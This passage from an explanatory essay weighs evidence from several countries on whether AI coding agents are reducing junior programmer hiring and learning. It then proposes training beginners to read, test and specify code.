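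That is a loss of contracts across many occupations, not a count of unemployed programmers. Some of the young people may have taken temporary jobs or jobs in less exposed occupations. The French data have the same problem with remote work, since Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes that jobs done from home tend to be easier to automate.

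In November, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics (2026), which also covers the study, says that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests a broader cause, though AI could still have contributed if hiring fell further in the exposed jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had made a substantial difference.

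*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), lists several possible causes of recent changes, including the recovery from the pandemic, rapid population shifts and trade tensions with the United States. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that employment grew at every level of exposure to AI between November 2022 and December 2025, but generally more slowly for people under 30 and for those without a degree. If AI were the main cause, one might expect graduates to do worse, because their jobs are usually more exposed.

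Researchers at the Bank of Canada looked instead at how easily unemployed people find work. Those from occupations more exposed to AI had become less likely to find a job relative to others, although workers in these occupations were no more likely to lose or leave one. The Logic reports that the estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. That period includes both the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT, and the researchers don't claim that AI alone caused the change.

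In Sweden, a weaker economy explains most of the fall in job advertisements, according to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026). Yet young people's position in AI-related fields worsened while employment of older workers rose. A downturn and AI may both be reducing junior hiring. If so, some of the jobs would return when the economy improves.

These findings from France, Canada and Sweden aren't specific to programmers. Together with the American data, they make it fairly likely that young people have a harder time getting into exposed occupations than in 2022. They are much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason, and they don't support the claim that experienced programmers are already losing their jobs in large numbers.

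### Learning to check code without writing it

Even a modest fall in junior hiring could later leave fewer people able to review code, because today's reviewers mostly learned to judge code by writing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience. Beginners have mostly book knowledge, and they normally gain experience at work.

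Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment Anthropic published in January 2026 on how using AI affects programmers' learning. Software engineers completed a task with a library that was new to them, some with AI and some without, and then took a quiz about the library. Those with AI were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored 17% lower on the quiz, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to correct an agent's mistakes.

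People who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it generate code. Asking questions may have helped them learn, but more curious engineers may also have been more likely to ask. The experiment covered one task and tested people soon afterwards, so it can't show whether they would become worse programmers over several years. It does suggest that a beginner can finish a job with AI without learning what it would once have taught them.

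Employers may also have less reason to train beginners. Suppose a beginner costs a company $80,000 a year and does routine work that would otherwise cost it $70,000. Training the beginner then costs the company a net $10,000 a year. If an agent can do the same routine work for $10,000, the net cost of training rises to $70,000. Each company would also prefer to hire programmers after a competitor has paid to train them. The industry could end up short of experienced programmers even though each company made a sensible choice.

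### Longer hours and fewer newcomers

Experienced programmers need time to teach, and AI doesn't necessarily free up that time. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied one American technology company, according to Scientific American. After adopting AI, employees took on more tasks, worked faster and put in longer hours, although the company hadn't required them to use it. Some sent prompts to the AI during lunch or meetings. Engineers also ended up helping colleagues whose AI-made programs were incomplete.

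Multitudes, a company that tracks engineering work, studied more than 500 developers and found that they merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. It's unclear whether the second figure means they worked longer days. If all commits rose as much as pull requests did, the share made outside normal hours fell. The company's interviews are more informative, because developers said they felt under pressure to get more done. Multitudes doesn't claim to have proved that AI caused the change.

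If part of the extra output comes from people working in the evenings, AI has raised output per hour by less than the output figures suggest. Longer hours also let a company meet higher demand for a while without hiring anyone.

Open-source projects give beginners another way to learn, since anyone can submit a change and get comments on it. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) followed 11,097 GitHub projects from January 2023 to May 2026 and compared changes at projects that adopted AI agents at different times. Adoption had no significant effect on the number of human contributors, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points. A measure of how deeply people reviewed changes rose by 5.3%.

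Newcomers' share of changes can fall even if no newcomers leave. If newcomers make ten of a project's 100 changes and agents then add another 50, the newcomers' share falls from 10% to under 7%. The drop appeared as soon as projects adopted agents and then stayed about the same, which looks more like dilution than newcomers gradually giving up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are not displacing people.

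Newcomers could still learn less. Gao and colleagues found that newcomers who used AI received the least feedback of anyone. A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, also described in Scientific American, found that open-source developers with AI spent more of their time writing code and less managing projects, which includes reviewing other people's contributions. Co-author Manuel Hoffmann said that people now have less need to interact with others and that this isn't necessarily bad. But it may be bad for beginners, who depend on more experienced developers to read their work. LLVM keeps AI away from its beginners' tasks, which is one way to protect that feedback.

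### Training for reading, testing and specifying

The best answer to these worries is that schools and employers can teach the new job directly. Book editors learn by editing, and few have to write a novel first. If Thomas is right that programmers resemble editors, beginners could spend most of their training on finding faults in code, testing it and describing exactly what a program should do.

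A teacher could plant bugs in a working program, as Yee did for expert reviewers, and have students look for them. Students could write tests for the shop's account-deletion feature before an agent builds it, then find out which cases they forgot. They could also give the same written request to two agents and explain why the programs behave differently. Agents can produce as many of these exercises as a class needs, and beginners would see far more code than they could write themselves.

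But students can read a program and wrongly believe they understand it. Spinellis has the same concern about reviewers. Students who write code discover their misunderstanding quickly because the program doesn't work. Good exercises would need to reveal it too, for example by asking students to predict what a program will do before they run it, or to repair a fault without AI. For the same reason, some practice in writing code by hand would probably remain useful, even for people who will never do it at work.

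Schools could test how much practice at writing code is necessary. They could train two groups for the same number of hours, one mostly by writing code and the other mostly by reading, testing and specifying it, and then ask both to find planted bugs in an unfamiliar program. If both groups did equally well, the industry could stop writing code by hand and still produce competent reviewers, if employers were willing to hire them as beginners.
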